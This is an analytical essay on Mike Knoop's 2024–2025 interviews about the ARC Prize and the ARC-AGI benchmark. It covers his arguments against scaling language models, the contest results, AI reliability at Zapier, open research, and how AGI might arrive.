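# Mike Knoop's interviews and talks on AGI, 2024 to 2025

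## Who Mike Knoop is, what ARC-AGI tests and where he spoke

Mike Knoop is a software entrepreneur who co-founded Zapier, which automates routine work by connecting other companies' applications. In June 2024 he and François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, launched the ARC Prize, a contest offering more than $1 million for open-source progress on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that Chollet published in 2019. People find most of the puzzles easy, but the AI systems of 2024 did badly on them. Knoop took this gap as evidence about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, though people disagree about the exact definition. Over the next eighteen months he made his case on podcasts and at events. He first argued that bigger language models alone would not reach AGI. He revised parts of this argument in 2025, by which time he and Chollet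 had also founded an AI lab, Ndea.

### From Zapier to the prize

Most of Zapier's customers are not programmers. In *Zapier's Mike Knoop launches ARC Prize to Jumpstart New Ideas for AGI*, an interview for the venture firm Sequoia Capital's podcast Training Data, Knoop said that Zapier connects 6,000 applications and that he had been "AI curious" since college. He had once presented the paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to the whole company. A January 2022 paper on chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a language model to work through a problem step by step before answering, changed his job. Knoop had thought he had already accounted for everything such models could do, but the paper described an ability that he believed most people had not expected, even though the technology had been available for more than a year.

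He was running product and engineering at the time, but by mid-2022 he had given that up and gone back to writing code with his co-founder Bryan Helmig. Yang (2024) reports in *Zapier Co-Founder on AI Agents and the Path to AGI* that Knoop asked the third founder, Wade Foster, to run all of Zapier so that Knoop could become an AI researcher. He and Helmig then spent six to twelve months building prototypes with language models. The reasons were partly commercial, since a company that builds on these models has to guess where they will stop improving. But Knoop said he also wanted to know, as a human being, whether AI was on course for AGI.

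Product work led him to benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare systems. On most of them, scores rose to human level, and they did so faster with each new test. Knoop had heard Chollet talk about ARC on Lex Fridman's podcast during the pandemic but had put the idea aside. When he came back to it, he expected the same pattern, but progress had been slowing for four years, as he told the host Nathan Labenz in The Cognitive Revolution's *The ARC Prize*.

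Knoop asked friends and researchers around San Francisco and found that perhaps nine in ten knew Chollet's name, but only one or two in ten had heard of ARC-AGI. About half of those had confused it with another test called ARC. Chollet's explanation was that benchmarks become famous when people make progress on them, and people were making very little on this one. Knoop put up a large prize partly to draw attention to the problem.

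### How an ARC-AGI puzzle works

ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle is a small data file with a few example pairs, each made up of an input grid and an output grid, followed by a test input with no output. Every cell holds a digit from 0 to 9, which websites display as a colour. Knoop said that swapping the whole palette would leave the puzzles just as solvable, with a possible exception for 0, which usually appears as black.

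Labenz mentioned, as the sort of rule a solver might hit on, filling in all the holes with yellow. Here is a miniature puzzle built on that rule, with 3 for green and 4 for yellow:

```
Example 1
0 0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0 0
0 3 3 3 0        0 3 3 3 0
0 3 0 3 0   ->   0 3 4 3 0
0 3 3 3 0        0 3 3 3 0
0 0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0 0

Example 2
3 3 3 3 0 3 3 0        3 3 3 3 0 3 3 0
3 0 0 3 0 3 0 0   ->   3 4 4 3 0 3 0 0
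3 3 3 3 0 3 3 0        3 3 3 3 0 3 3 0

Test
0 3 3 3 3 3
0 3 0 3 0 3   ->   ?
0 3 3 3 3 3
```

The solver first notices what stands out, here the green outlines. From the first pair alone, "paint the middle cell yellow" is a reasonable guess. The second pair rules it out, because both cells of the wider hole change. It also rules out "paint any cell that has green above and below it", since the gap in the open shape on the right stays black. Filling every fully enclosed hole fits both pairs. On the test grid, that rule turns the middle row into 0 3 4 3 4 3 and leaves the other two rows alone. The solver has to produce the complete output grid.

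The next puzzle has a different rule, but Knoop conceded that people get faster as they work through a set because they begin to recognise the kinds of transformation its designers use.

Labenz had paid attention to his own thinking while solving some of these puzzles, and said he usually couldn't tell how he came up with the rule. Knoop agreed that guessing the rule is the hard part. He said that noticing shapes is perception, which deep learning already does well. He also said that people seem to test three to five candidate rules in their heads, while a brute-force program might try thousands.

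The puzzles require no language and no knowledge of the world. They draw on what Chollet calls core knowledge priors, basic notions such as objects, goals, symmetry and rotation that children pick up very early. Knoop counts seven or eight of them. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe the benchmark series as a measure of "few-shot generalization on novel tasks", meaning the ability to find, from a few examples, a rule that holds for a new case.

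### The 2024 contest

Entrants built their systems using public puzzles and were judged on a private set of 100. Chollet had made those 100 in 2019, and the 2020, 2022 and 2023 contests used them too. Very few people had seen them, apart from a couple of adults who worked through every puzzle to confirm that humans could solve it. The secrecy matters because a system trained on most of the internet may already have been trained on any published answer. An entry that solved 85% of the private set by 10 November 2024 would win a grand prize of $500,000, provided its makers put the code in the public domain. When Knoop spoke to Labenz in July, the best score was 39%.

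Kaggle, the website that hosted the contest, gave each entry 12 hours on one P100, an older Nvidia processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. That works out at 7.2 minutes a puzzle. Labenz estimated the computing cost at about a dollar for someone who owned the hardware, and Knoop put the rental price at $20 or $30. Entries had no internet connection, so they could not use GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini, which run on their makers' servers. Entrants could train their own models for as long as they liked beforehand and keep adjusting them during the 12 hours.

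Knoop described the internet ban as a practical way to prevent cheating and leaks. His reason for limiting computing power was more theoretical. With unlimited computing power, a program could generate every possible transformation and check each one, and Knoop did not want to call that intelligence. He admitted that nobody knew how much computing power the puzzles required, and he expected to raise the limit over the years because the leading entries were already using all 12 hours. The organisers ran a separate leaderboard for large commercial models, which used public puzzles and allowed up to $10,000 of paid model use. Entries on it were not eligible for the grand prize.

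Knoop himself raised a weakness in the test. Analysts pooled the entries from the 2020 contest and found that together they had solved some 40% to 50% of the puzzles by brute-force search, although the best single entry solved only about 20%. A score of 40% to 50% is therefore weak evidence of general ability, and the case for the benchmark depends on the puzzles that search cannot solve.

Labenz also pointed out a weakness in the rules, which limit the cost of solving the puzzles but not the cost of preparing for them. Knoop answered that humans had a long preparation too, because the brain evolved over a vast number of lifetimes. The comparison is fair, but the contest still measures only part of what Chollet means by efficiency. At the end of 2024 the top score on the private set was 53%, according to ARC Prize, and nobody had won the grand prize.

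### Two definitions of AGI

*On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet's 2019 paper, set out his definition and introduced the benchmark. Knoop's shortest version of the definition is "the efficiency of acquiring new skills". On this view, a high score on any one task proves little, because a developer can achieve one with enough training data. The definition instead concerns how far a system can go beyond familiar tasks when it starts with little knowledge. Pat Grady, one of the hosts of Training Data, asked whether efficiency meant computing power or data. Knoop warned that he would probably summarise Chollet badly and referred listeners to the paper for the formal treatment. In his own looser account, a weak system copes only with tasks close to its training, while a strong one handles a much wider range from the same starting point.

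The rival definition makes AGI a system that can do most of the economically useful work that people do. Knoop credited OpenAI with popularising it, and thought the investor Vinod Khosla might have coined it. By his account, it also had contractual force, because OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft let OpenAI keep all later intellectual property once it reached that point. He thought the definition a perfectly good goal, but objected that a system could meet it without being general. On Training Data he said that existing designs might be "within spitting distance" of meeting it, which he thought revealed more about most people's jobs than about AGI. Later that July, he told Labenz that existing narrow AI could already meet it. He also had little patience with people who regard AGI as undefinable, since without a definition nobody can build a benchmark or measure progress.

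Knoop liked to use games to show the difference. AI systems had beaten people at chess, Go, poker and Diplomacy, but he said researchers had to start again for each new game, with new algorithms and training data and often far more computing power. He said he could teach his two hosts a new card game "in probably about an hour", and a board game in a couple of hours.

This goes too far as a history of game-playing AI. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go in 2017 with a single algorithm, though its developers retrained it from scratch for each game. But AlphaZero played millions of games against itself to learn them, so the contrast with a person learning a card game in an hour still holds, and Chollet's definition depends on that contrast.

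Labenz preferred a less demanding definition of intelligence. He would call a system intelligent if it succeeded at a task for which nobody could write down an explicit procedure, such as recognising handwritten digits, however much training it had needed. Knoop saw common ground but thought this definition would allow brute force to count as intelligence. His hunch was that intelligence might have arisen through efficiency, since an early organism that moved at random would waste energy and meet predators. Much of the disagreement is about what "intelligence" should mean, and a reader who sides with Labenz can accept every ARC-AGI score and still see more progress towards AGI than Knoop did in 2024.

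### The appearances and what survives of them

Knoop joined Chollet on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in June 2024 and made at least a dozen other appearances by the end of 2025, though the evidence for these is uneven. The best evidence is the transcripts of three solo interviews, on Training Data, The Cognitive Revolution and TBPN, a daily live show about technology, which he visited in November 2025. The podcast directory Metacast (2024) dates the Training Data episode to 2 July 2024 and the Cognitive Revolution episode to 13 July.

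A transcript records both an argument and how it held up under questioning. Knoop told Labenz, for instance, that the job in an ARC-AGI puzzle is to write a program that generates the right output. Labenz pointed out that the test requires only the output, and Knoop more or less conceded. The exchange shows an assumption about how someone will eventually solve the puzzles, which a summary would probably have left out. The transcripts do contain mishearings, such as "IPO ownership" in The Cognitive Revolution's account of what Microsoft loses, where Training Data's has "IP". TBPN's transcript identifies Knoop only as "Speaker 9".

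Yang's interview, for the newsletter and podcast Behind the Craft, is an edited question-and-answer text, so some of the wording may be Yang's. In it, Knoop attributes his career change to research papers that showed AI's accuracy nearing 80%. In both 2024 transcripts, he names the chain-of-thought paper.

Speaker notes set out an argument as the speaker planned it, without interruptions. ARC Prize's *2024 University Tour* (2024) bills Knoop and Chollet together, so its slogans should be attributed to the organisation rather than to Knoop. Arize's *Zapier Founder Mike Knoop on Automation to AGI* provides the abstract of his July 2024 conference talk in San Francisco, which is good evidence of his theme but weaker evidence of his wording.

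The two joint interviews of spring 2025 need the most care because their notes do not separate the two guests' views. They are Machine Learning Street Talk's *ARC Prize v2 Launch!* (2025) and FirstMark's *Chasing Real AGI* (2025), an episode of The MAD Podcast. FirstMark's notes use the phrase "they explain", and the two men agree on so much that one cannot safely guess who made which point.

Hosts' show notes tend to leave out a guest's qualifications. The notes for No Priors' *How the ARC Prize is democratizing the race to AGI* (2024) say the episode covers why Knoop thinks language models "will not get us to AGI". But three weeks later, on Training Data, he allowed that something like a language model might form one component of a winning ARC-AGI entry. Biewald's (2025) notes to a 72-minute conversation, *R1, OpenAI’s o3, and the ARC-AGI Benchmark*, call for the same caution. Two third-party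 summaries of earlier TBPN visits, TBPN Digest's *Mike Knoop* (2025) and *ARC Prize launches V3 interactive benchmark and $10K agent contest* (2025), call for more. These establish the date and the subjects he discussed, but readers should not quote them as Knoop's words.

| Date | Programme or event | Host and format | Surviving record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 June 2024 | No Priors | Elad Gil, solo interview | Show notes, chapter list |
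| 2 July 2024 | Training Data, from Sequoia Capital | Sonya Huang and Pat Grady, solo interview | Transcript |
| 11 July 2024 | Arize:Observe, San Francisco, from Arize | Conference talk | Abstract |
| 13 July 2024 | The Cognitive Revolution | Nathan Labenz, solo interview | Transcript |
| 24 October 2024 | University tour, from ARC Prize | Prepared talk | Speaker notes, tour announcement |
| 1 December 2024 | Behind the Craft, from Yang | Peter Yang, solo interview | Edited text, chapter list |
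| 4 February 2025 | Gradient Dissent, from Biewald | Lukas Biewald, solo interview | Show notes |
| 24 March 2025 | Machine Learning Street Talk | Joint interview with Chollet | Show notes |
| 3 April 2025 | The MAD Podcast, from FirstMark | Matt Turck, joint interview with Chollet | Show notes, chapter list |
| 19 June 2025 | TBPN | Live interview | Summary by TBPN Digest |
| 18 July 2025 | TBPN | Live interview | Summary by TBPN Digest |
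| 18 November 2025 | TBPN | John Coogan and Jordi Hays, live solo interview | Transcript with numbered speakers |

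## Why he said in summer 2024 that scaling language models would not reach AGI

When the hosts of Training Data asked Knoop for his most contrarian opinion about AI, he answered, "Scale is not all you need. New ideas are needed." Scaling means improving a model by adding training data, computing power and parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Scaling had made large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, the leading labs' main product. Knoop thought most of those labs were privately working on new ideas too, whatever they said in public. *The New Ideas Needed for AGI*, Sequoia Capital's essay about the interview, also argues that reasoning needs something other than language, an argument Knoop did not make on the show.

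### A benchmark that barely moved

He began by contrasting the slow progress on ARC-AGI with the rapid gains on other benchmarks. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) give the figures in *ARC Prize 2024*, their technical report on the contest. The best entry solved 20% of the private puzzles in 2020, and four years later the record was only 33%. LLMs on their own did much worse. GPT-3 solved none of the 400 public evaluation puzzles when researchers asked it directly for the answers, and GPT-4o, a far stronger model from 2024, solved 9%.

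Knoop acknowledged that AI also did badly on other tests, such as SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix problems in real software. He thought ARC-AGI was special because Chollet had built it to fit his own definition of general intelligence. He also said that the strongest evidence for that definition was probably that the benchmark had gone unbeaten since 2019. This argument is partly circular, because slow progress on ARC-AGI shows slow progress towards AGI only if the test measures general intelligence, and Knoop was using the slow progress to argue that it does.

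Progress may have been slow partly because the problem got little attention. The 2020 contest offered $20,000 in prizes, and the 2022 and 2023 contests offered $100,000 each. Knoop said that about 300 teams entered in 2023, nearly all of them outsiders to AI research. He said he knew of only a handful of big labs that had ever tried, and that they had done so years earlier with weaker models.

### Memorisation, and how much he conceded

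Knoop attributed the low scores to LLMs "effectively doing very high dimensional memorization". They store an enormous number of examples and can apply them in slightly different settings. In his view, they could not take apart what they had learned and recombine it on the spot for a task unlike anything in their training data. An ARC-AGI puzzle requires this because its rule is new.

LLMs are known for picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt, and Labenz pointed out that an ARC-AGI puzzle looks like the same thing. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper called them "few-shot learners" for this ability. Knoop thought "learning" was the wrong word. He said a small model might need five or ten good examples, while a large one needs one or none. He took this to mean that the large model had seen more similar tasks in training, so the prompt only had to steer it to the right place in its memory. He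 thought LLMs could make connections more abstract than word-for-word repetition, but that the programs in their training data still limited them.

Labenz said he would bet the other way on scaling. He described a 2022 paper that wrote out gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment by which neural networks learn, as a pattern of weights, and then found the same pattern in models trained in the ordinary way. If that is right, a model runs a small learning procedure on the examples in its prompt, which did not sound like memorisation to Labenz. He had also used language models heavily for three years, and in his introduction to the episode he called the progress in reasoning "unmistakable". He agreed, though, that the best models' trouble with ARC-AGI seemed important.

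Knoop replied that of course LLMs generalise, which was why they were worth money. He said they were more general than anything before 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design they all use. But he said generalisation had not improved since, because newer models still used the same design.

This is a weaker claim than the one about memorisation, and it doesn't answer the 2022 paper. A shared design doesn't settle the matter either, because people who believe in scaling expect a bigger transformer to generalise further than a small one. The rise from 0% to 9% is some evidence for Knoop's view, but it comes from a single benchmark.

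### The BERT experiment

Knoop then cited a paper that he thought suggested the training method was the problem. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained BERT, an older and smaller transformer from Google, on simple logic problems. A typical problem might be "Alice is smart and cautious. Anyone smart is evil. Anyone evil and cautious is sad. Is Alice sad?" The adjectives are arbitrary. This problem takes two steps to solve, and the hardest ones take six.

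The researchers generated problems in two ways. In the "rules first" set, they picked facts and rules at random and worked out what followed. In the "answers first" set, they decided which statements would be true and then picked facts and rules to match. Both methods can produce any problem of this type, so a model that had learned to reason should do equally well on both sets. The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent; random guessing would score 50.

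| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

The researchers also set BERT's weights by hand so that each layer carried out one step of deduction. This version solved every problem of up to ten steps. Knoop concluded that the transformer might be good enough and that backpropagation, the standard way to work out how to adjust a network's weights, was failing to find the right weights.

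He had the gist of the paper right but some details wrong. He said each set had 500 examples, making clear that the number was a stand-in. The real figure was 560,000. He also said that accuracy fell steadily to below 50% as the problems got longer. It never fell below 53%, and the model trained on the "answers first" set did worst at two steps and then partly recovered.

His conclusion also goes beyond the experiment. Zhang and colleagues blamed statistical clues in the data, which BERT learned to use. For instance, a problem with many rules is more likely to have the answer "true". When the researchers removed that one clue from the "rules first" training set, accuracy on the six-step "answers first" problems rose from 57.3% to 68.1%. They trained only with backpropagation. But they also showed that removing several clues at once quickly becomes impractical, so Knoop could fairly say that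 better data alone was unlikely to fix the problem.

The link to ARC-AGI is even weaker. BERT applied rules that the researchers gave it, whereas the hard part of an ARC-AGI puzzle is finding the rule, a kind of reasoning that Zhang and colleagues explicitly left out. BERT also had to answer at once, without the chain-of-thought steps that had so impressed Knoop in 2022.

### Greenblatt's 8,000 programs

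Days after the prize launched, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, got a surprisingly good score with GPT-4o. *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (Greenblatt, 2024) describes the method. He showed the model each puzzle as an image and in several text formats, and asked it to reason about the rule and write a Python program to apply it. He collected about 5,000 programs per puzzle and ran each one on the example pairs. He then showed GPT-4o the outputs of the 12 most promising programs and collected about 3,000 attempts at repairing them. He chose the final answer by a vote among the programs that got all the examples right.

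This solved 50% of a sample of 100 public puzzles, with three guesses at each. According to ARC Prize, a version with 2,048 programs per puzzle went on the public leaderboard. It solved 42% of the 400 public puzzles and 43% of a "semi-private" set of 100, which the organisers had not published but did run through commercial models.

Knoop said on Training Data that people might at first take Greenblatt's result as proof that scale was enough. He thought the new idea was the "outer loop", code that prompts GPT-4o for programs, tests them and keeps the ones that work, and that this might be the frontier of LLM reasoning. The scores give his view some support, since GPT-4o without the loop scored only 9% on the public set and 5% on the semi-private one. He told Labenz that the brute-force entries of 2020 had tried tens or hundreds of thousands of candidates per puzzle, while Greenblatt needed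 about 2,000. Knoop suspected that GPT-4o had benefited from solution code that earlier contestants had put online, but he thought the similar score on the unpublished puzzles showed that something real was going on.

Greenblatt drew nearly the opposite lesson, writing that progress had not stalled and that he expected scale to solve ARC-AGI as it had solved other benchmarks. He argued that a few thousand random Python programs would almost never include the right one, so GPT-4o must already be inferring something close to the rule from the examples. He counted that as learning, though much weaker than a person's. He also blamed many of the failures on GPT-4o's poor vision, because it often misread the colours in larger grids.

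The two readings are partly compatible. The loop added more than 30 percentage points, which it could not have done with a model that could not make useful proposals. To tell the two readings apart, someone would have to run the same loop with a stronger model. Greenblatt gave a 60% chance that a next-generation model with much better vision would beat typical online crowd workers this way.

### What a puzzle costs, and why Knoop cared

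Greenblatt's entry spent the public leaderboard's full $10,000 allowance on the 500 puzzles in both sets, or $20 per puzzle. Knoop estimated that renting the contest machine would cost $20 to $30, or 20 to 30 cents for each of the contest's 100 puzzles. The public leaderboard therefore allowed roughly 70 to 100 times as much money per puzzle.

Other people's ratios are much larger because they counted differently. During the interview, Labenz calculated a ratio of 10,000 by pricing the contest machine at a cent per puzzle, as if the entrant owned it, and dividing the $10,000 by 100 puzzles. Knoop mentioned the figure of 500 only near the end. Chollet and colleagues give a ratio of about 1,000, comparing $10 of computing for a contest entry with $10,000 for a public one, without adjusting for the number of puzzles.

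The public leaderboard was only a few points ahead, at 42% against 39%, despite the extra money. Knoop found this interesting, and the technical report later described the same pattern as a sign that better algorithms matter more than massive computing power. But the two scores came from different methods, so they don't show how much more computing would improve either one. Greenblatt measured this for his own method and found that each doubling of the number of programs added about three percentage points. He estimated that reaching 70% would take around two million programs per puzzle. Chollet and colleagues estimated that reaching 85% would take about 100 million programs per puzzle and cost millions of dollars for 100 puzzles.

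Numbers like these are why Knoop wanted efficiency in the definition of intelligence. Without it, a rich enough entrant could get a high score just by spending more. Labenz was not convinced that this would matter much in practice. If a brute-force system became fast and cheap enough to compete with people, he said, it would transform daily life whether or not anyone called it intelligent. Greenblatt objected to the tight limits because a method that costs ten times as much as human labour today will probably cost far less in a few years, and a contest that excludes it would not give early warning of that. Knoop partly agreed. He expected that once someone reached a score on the public leaderboard, others would work out how to match it within the contest's limits, much as other runners soon ran a four-minute mile after the first one did.

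### The solution he had in mind

Early ARC-AGI entrants studied the public puzzles and wrote a domain-specific language (DSL), a small set of basic operations such as "rotate the grid" or "recolour a shape". A program then tried combinations of these operations until one fitted the examples. Knoop said that this approach had taken the record from 20% to about 30%. Jack Cole, the leader in summer 2024, had pushed it close to 40% with test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights on each puzzle before it answers. His model had 220 million parameters, which was tiny by the standards of the time. Knoop thought that just combining the existing methods would probably get to about 50%.

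To reach 85%, he expected to need two new parts, both using deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks). One would generate the DSL as it processed the puzzles. A hand-written DSL fails when a puzzle needs an operation that nobody thought of. For example, the hole-filling puzzle is easy with an operation that finds enclosed areas and very awkward without one.

The other part would guide the search. With 100 operations there are ten billion possible programs of five steps, far too many to try. If a network could narrow each step to three likely operations, only 243 programs would remain, and ordinary code could check those against the examples. This kind of search is called program synthesis, and Knoop thought people did something similar when they used perception to pick the few rules worth testing. His best guess was that the winning system would combine a seven-billion-parameter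 model with 10,000 lines of code. He thought it might include a transformer, but was less confident that it would include an LLM in its existing form.

Knoop took a slower approach in his own side project. He noted that the human brain's program-synthesis engine had emerged through evolution rather than design. He wanted to search automatically, without backpropagation, for a network design from which such an engine would emerge. He pictured a densely connected network in which the search would only set each connection to one (present) or zero (absent).

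Researchers had already used a great deal of computing power on architecture search, with few useful results. Knoop thought this was because academic labs could not afford a wide search and ended up adjusting details such as the number of layers. He hoped that the cheaper computing of 2024 would change this, but he had no results yet and called it a longer bet. It was also a bet on scale. Knoop admired Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that methods that use more computing power win in the end, and he thought architecture search was the one area where nobody had properly applied that lesson.

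### His forecasts and the 2024 result

Before the contest began, Knoop expected a score of 85% to take at least three or four years. Two or three weeks into it, he said on Training Data that a score of 50% was "quite likely" before the November deadline and that 85% would be a pleasant surprise. In July, he told Labenz that existing language-model architectures might reach "50 or 60%" but would not win the grand prize.

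The first forecast came true. Cole's team, MindsAI, finished on 55.5% but could not win a prize because it kept its code private. The ARChitects won first place with 53.5%. The record had risen by more than 22 points in five months, after rising about 13 points in the previous four years, and 1,430 teams had taken part. That fits Knoop's belief that the problem needed more people with ideas, and suggests that neglect had caused part of the earlier stall.

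Both teams used test-time training on language models. The ARChitects' model had eight billion parameters, close to the size Knoop had guessed for a system that would score 85%. Chollet and colleagues report that no language model predicting the grids directly had passed 11% without such training, which supports Knoop's complaint that models stay frozen after training. (Their table gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 14% on the semi-private puzzles, so the exact ceiling is doubtful.) But the winners passed 50% by adapting LLMs, the technology he thought was drawing researchers away from new ideas.

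The contest hardly tested his own proposal. Programs written with the help of LLMs scored in the 40s, little better than the 40% that one entrant reached with brute-force search alone. Nobody had yet tried using a specialised network to guide each step of the search, probably because it was technically difficult. His ceiling of 50 or 60% held in the contest, but OpenAI's o3 put it in doubt that December.

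## His views on reliability, open research, regulation and the arrival of AGI

Knoop wanted a new kind of AI for a practical reason as well as a scientific one. Zapier's customers wanted software that would do their work for them, but few trusted AI enough to let it run unsupervised. The models could often do a task, but not correctly every time. Knoop expected a solution to ARC-AGI to make AI reliable, and this expectation also affected how he thought AGI would arrive.

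### Why customers kept watch

Knoop told Sequoia Capital's hosts that Zapier was running about 10 million AI tasks a month by summer 2024. Its most successful internal use of AI still needed people. Zapier publishes ready-made automations called templates, each of which needs an appealing description and an exact match between the data fields of two applications. A contractor could write about 10 a day. After an employee built a system that drafted them with OpenAI's models, each contractor could check about 1,000 a day. The contractors threw away the bad ones because new ones cost so little.

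When a reviewer checks an AI system's work, errors do little harm, but the reviewer's time limits how much the system can do. Zapier designed its AI bots, launched earlier in 2024, to work without a reviewer. A user gives a bot access to some accounts and writes its rules in ordinary language. Knoop pictured the possible uses as concentric rings, with the safest in the middle. Customers let the bots do tasks such as summarising an inbox, where they could accept a result that was right nine times out of ten. For work that involved their own customers, he told Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution, their willingness to experiment was "pretty much nonexistent".

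Zapier had made an embarrassing mistake of its own when it let an AI system choose which channel to post a message in on Slack, the workplace chat service. The system posted user content in a channel shared with a partner company. Engineers then added fixed rules so that the AI could write a message but could not freely choose where it went. Zapier's older automations do exactly the same thing every time, but they are harder to set up and break easily.

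Errors also add up over several steps. Knoop gave the example of a model that gets each step right 80% of the time. If the errors were independent, it would complete three steps correctly about 51% of the time and five steps about 33% of the time. To complete five steps correctly 95% of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99% of the time.

Knoop gave no failure rates for the bots and no breakdown of what customers used them for. His account is good evidence of what Zapier's customers feared, but it can't establish how much unreliability held back automation across the economy.

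### Would solving ARC-AGI fix it?

Knoop said that a program able to solve ARC-AGI would generalise from a few basic notions to unfamiliar tasks with "exacting accuracy". He told Labenz that the particular notions were arbitrary, so developers could replace shapes and symmetry with the basics of another kind of work. A user would give the system a couple of examples instead of writing code. The examples might show it summarising emails from important people. Knoop thought that existing systems might then do the wrong thing with an email from the user's former boss, whereas a system that generalised well would handle it correctly.

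Part of this reliability comes from program synthesis, because an ordinary program found by search gives the same output for the same input every time. But it will be consistently wrong if the examples fit two rules and the search picks the wrong one. Knoop also blurred the difference between solving the benchmark and being reliable. On Training Data, he said that a solution "at 85 or 100%" would mean 100% reliability. But a system that got each step right 85% of the time would get five steps in a row right only 44% of the time.

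Labenz questioned the connection. When he wanted a model to be dependable, he usually narrowed its job and trained it on more examples. He also thought a human assistant might mishandle the former boss's email, and would need more context rather than more intelligence.

Knoop replied that the system should ask the user what to do. Zapier had tried to build this into its bots, but they were also unreliable at deciding when to ask. Labenz thought that knowing when to ask was "a pretty different sort of generalization from ARC", though he accepted that a user might teach it by example. Knoop could have replied with a point he had made earlier in the conversation, that a few ARC-AGI puzzles are deliberately ambiguous and that people who attempt them can tell they lack information, keep several rules in mind and use a first attempt to learn more.

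Knoop described how a Zapier customer gets a bot to work. The customer asks it to summarise emails from the boss, but it also summarises other people's because the customer never said who the boss was. The customer adds the boss's address. A few days later the bot misses a message because the boss sent it from a personal account, so the customer adds the boss's name as well. Knoop said this kind of adjustment was the only way Zapier had found to make the bots reliable enough for people to trust and pay for.

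The story supports Labenz, since both corrections supplied a missing fact, and the bot could not have worked out who the boss was by reasoning alone. Knoop wanted a future system to learn from the activity of all Zapier's users, so that each new customer would not have to repeat the same corrections. The system might then learn that bosses often have two addresses, but that would also be giving it more context. The Slack mistake is harder to classify, because Knoop did not say whether anyone had told the system which channels outsiders could read.

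He returned to the argument the following January in ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025), which he almost certainly wrote, since it describes in the first person conversations with hundreds of Zapier's customers. It calls reliability the "number one issue" holding back automation and says that evidence was starting to confirm the link between progress on ARC-AGI and reliability. It also mentions that Anthropic, OpenAI and Apple were introducing agents, AI systems that carry out tasks for a user, though a product launch is weak evidence that the product is reliable. The analysis asks for less than Knoop had in 2024, saying that greater reliability need not mean perfect accuracy. A system might still fail, but more predictably, so that users could correct it with better instructions.

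The show notes for his February 2025 interview on Gradient Dissent, a podcast from the AI software company Weights & Biases, list reliability as "the biggest hurdle for automation adoption". The wording is the host's, but it matches the January analysis.

### Open research and where the money went

Knoop thought AI was short of ideas and that secrecy was making the shortage worse. His main evidence was the history of GPT. In 2014 Ilya Sutskever and colleagues at Google published a network that turned one sequence of words into another, such as an English sentence into a French one. Dzmitry Bahdanau, then at Jacobs University, contributed attention, which lets a network draw on the most relevant parts of its input as it produces each word. In 2017 Ashish Vaswani, Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google built the transformer around attention. Alec Radford and Sutskever, by then at OpenAI, used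 it for the GPT models.

Knoop said this could only have happened because each group published its work. His sequence is a little too neat, since the Sutskever and Bahdanau papers came out in the same month, September 2014. But OpenAI did build on a design that Google had published, and that step matters most to his argument.

By 2024 AI labs had become more secretive. Knoop complained that OpenAI's GPT-4 paper gave no technical details, and that Google had not explained how Gemini could handle a million tokens (word fragments) at once. He blamed the market, because these methods had become very valuable. He also thought the labs had an interest in telling everyone that scale was enough, since this discouraged competitors.

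He told Labenz that investors had put $20 billion into language-model start-ups in 2023 and "maybe like a couple 100,000,000" into start-ups working on new routes to AGI. He called this "literally 20 to 1", but the ratio of those amounts is about 100 to 1. The January 2025 analysis also gives roughly $20 billion and $200 million, though for 2023–24, so he probably misstated the ratio rather than the amounts.

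Knoop called the smaller figure his own rough count and did not list the companies in it. The comparison leaves out the new ideas he thought the large labs were pursuing privately, so the gap in start-up funding probably exaggerates how neglected such ideas are.

The ARC Prize was his attempt to counter this by paying only entrants who published their code. Labenz asked whether someone might get a high score and then use the method to start a company. Knoop said this could happen, and that founders on Twitter were already joking about $10 million salaries for anyone with a solution. If someone did keep a solution private, the contest would continue until somebody else published one. He expected the wait to be short, because in the 2020 contest, whenever one entrant moved ahead by three or four points, the others caught up within days.

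Knoop continued to support open research in 2025. The January analysis calls the openness of R1, the reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, "a great thing for the world", but notes that DeepSeek had not published everything needed to recreate R1 from scratch. In July, ARC Prize (2025) quoted Knoop as saying, "We are idea-constrained for AGI." In its results for the 2025 contest, ARC Prize reported that all the winning solutions and papers were open source. Entrants submitted 90 papers, up from 47 the year before.

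### A gradual and "boring" arrival

Labenz asked what would happen if Knoop's side project, an automatic search for new network designs, began to work. Labenz saw "takeoff" potential in it, meaning that AI progress might feed on itself and become very fast. Knoop answered that the first use of AGI would be "very boring", with developers using it to make existing products more accurate. He said an ARC-AGI solution would not be the AGI that people imagined and would not suddenly make robots work perfectly. He compared it to the invention of the transformer, which other people spent years learning to use.

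On Training Data, he described the arrival of AGI as a "stair step" in which each technology builds on the last. Society would see what each new system could do and have time to decide where to allow it.

This is a reasonable account of how companies adopt a new tool, but it doesn't answer Labenz's question. A search that finds better AI designs could speed up the next search, and Knoop did not explain why that process would stay slow. Earlier in the interview, he said that weak AGI systems would one day help design harder benchmarks. Labenz replied that this would be a sign of takeoff, and Knoop moved on to types of benchmark.

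His hopes for AI make the omission more important. At the end of the Training Data interview, he said that without AGI, the human in the loop would always limit the pace of invention. He wanted AI to help discover new medicines, new physics and "how to build AI". If AI took over the work of building AI, the world might have much less time to adjust between steps.

### Regulation and the case for acting early

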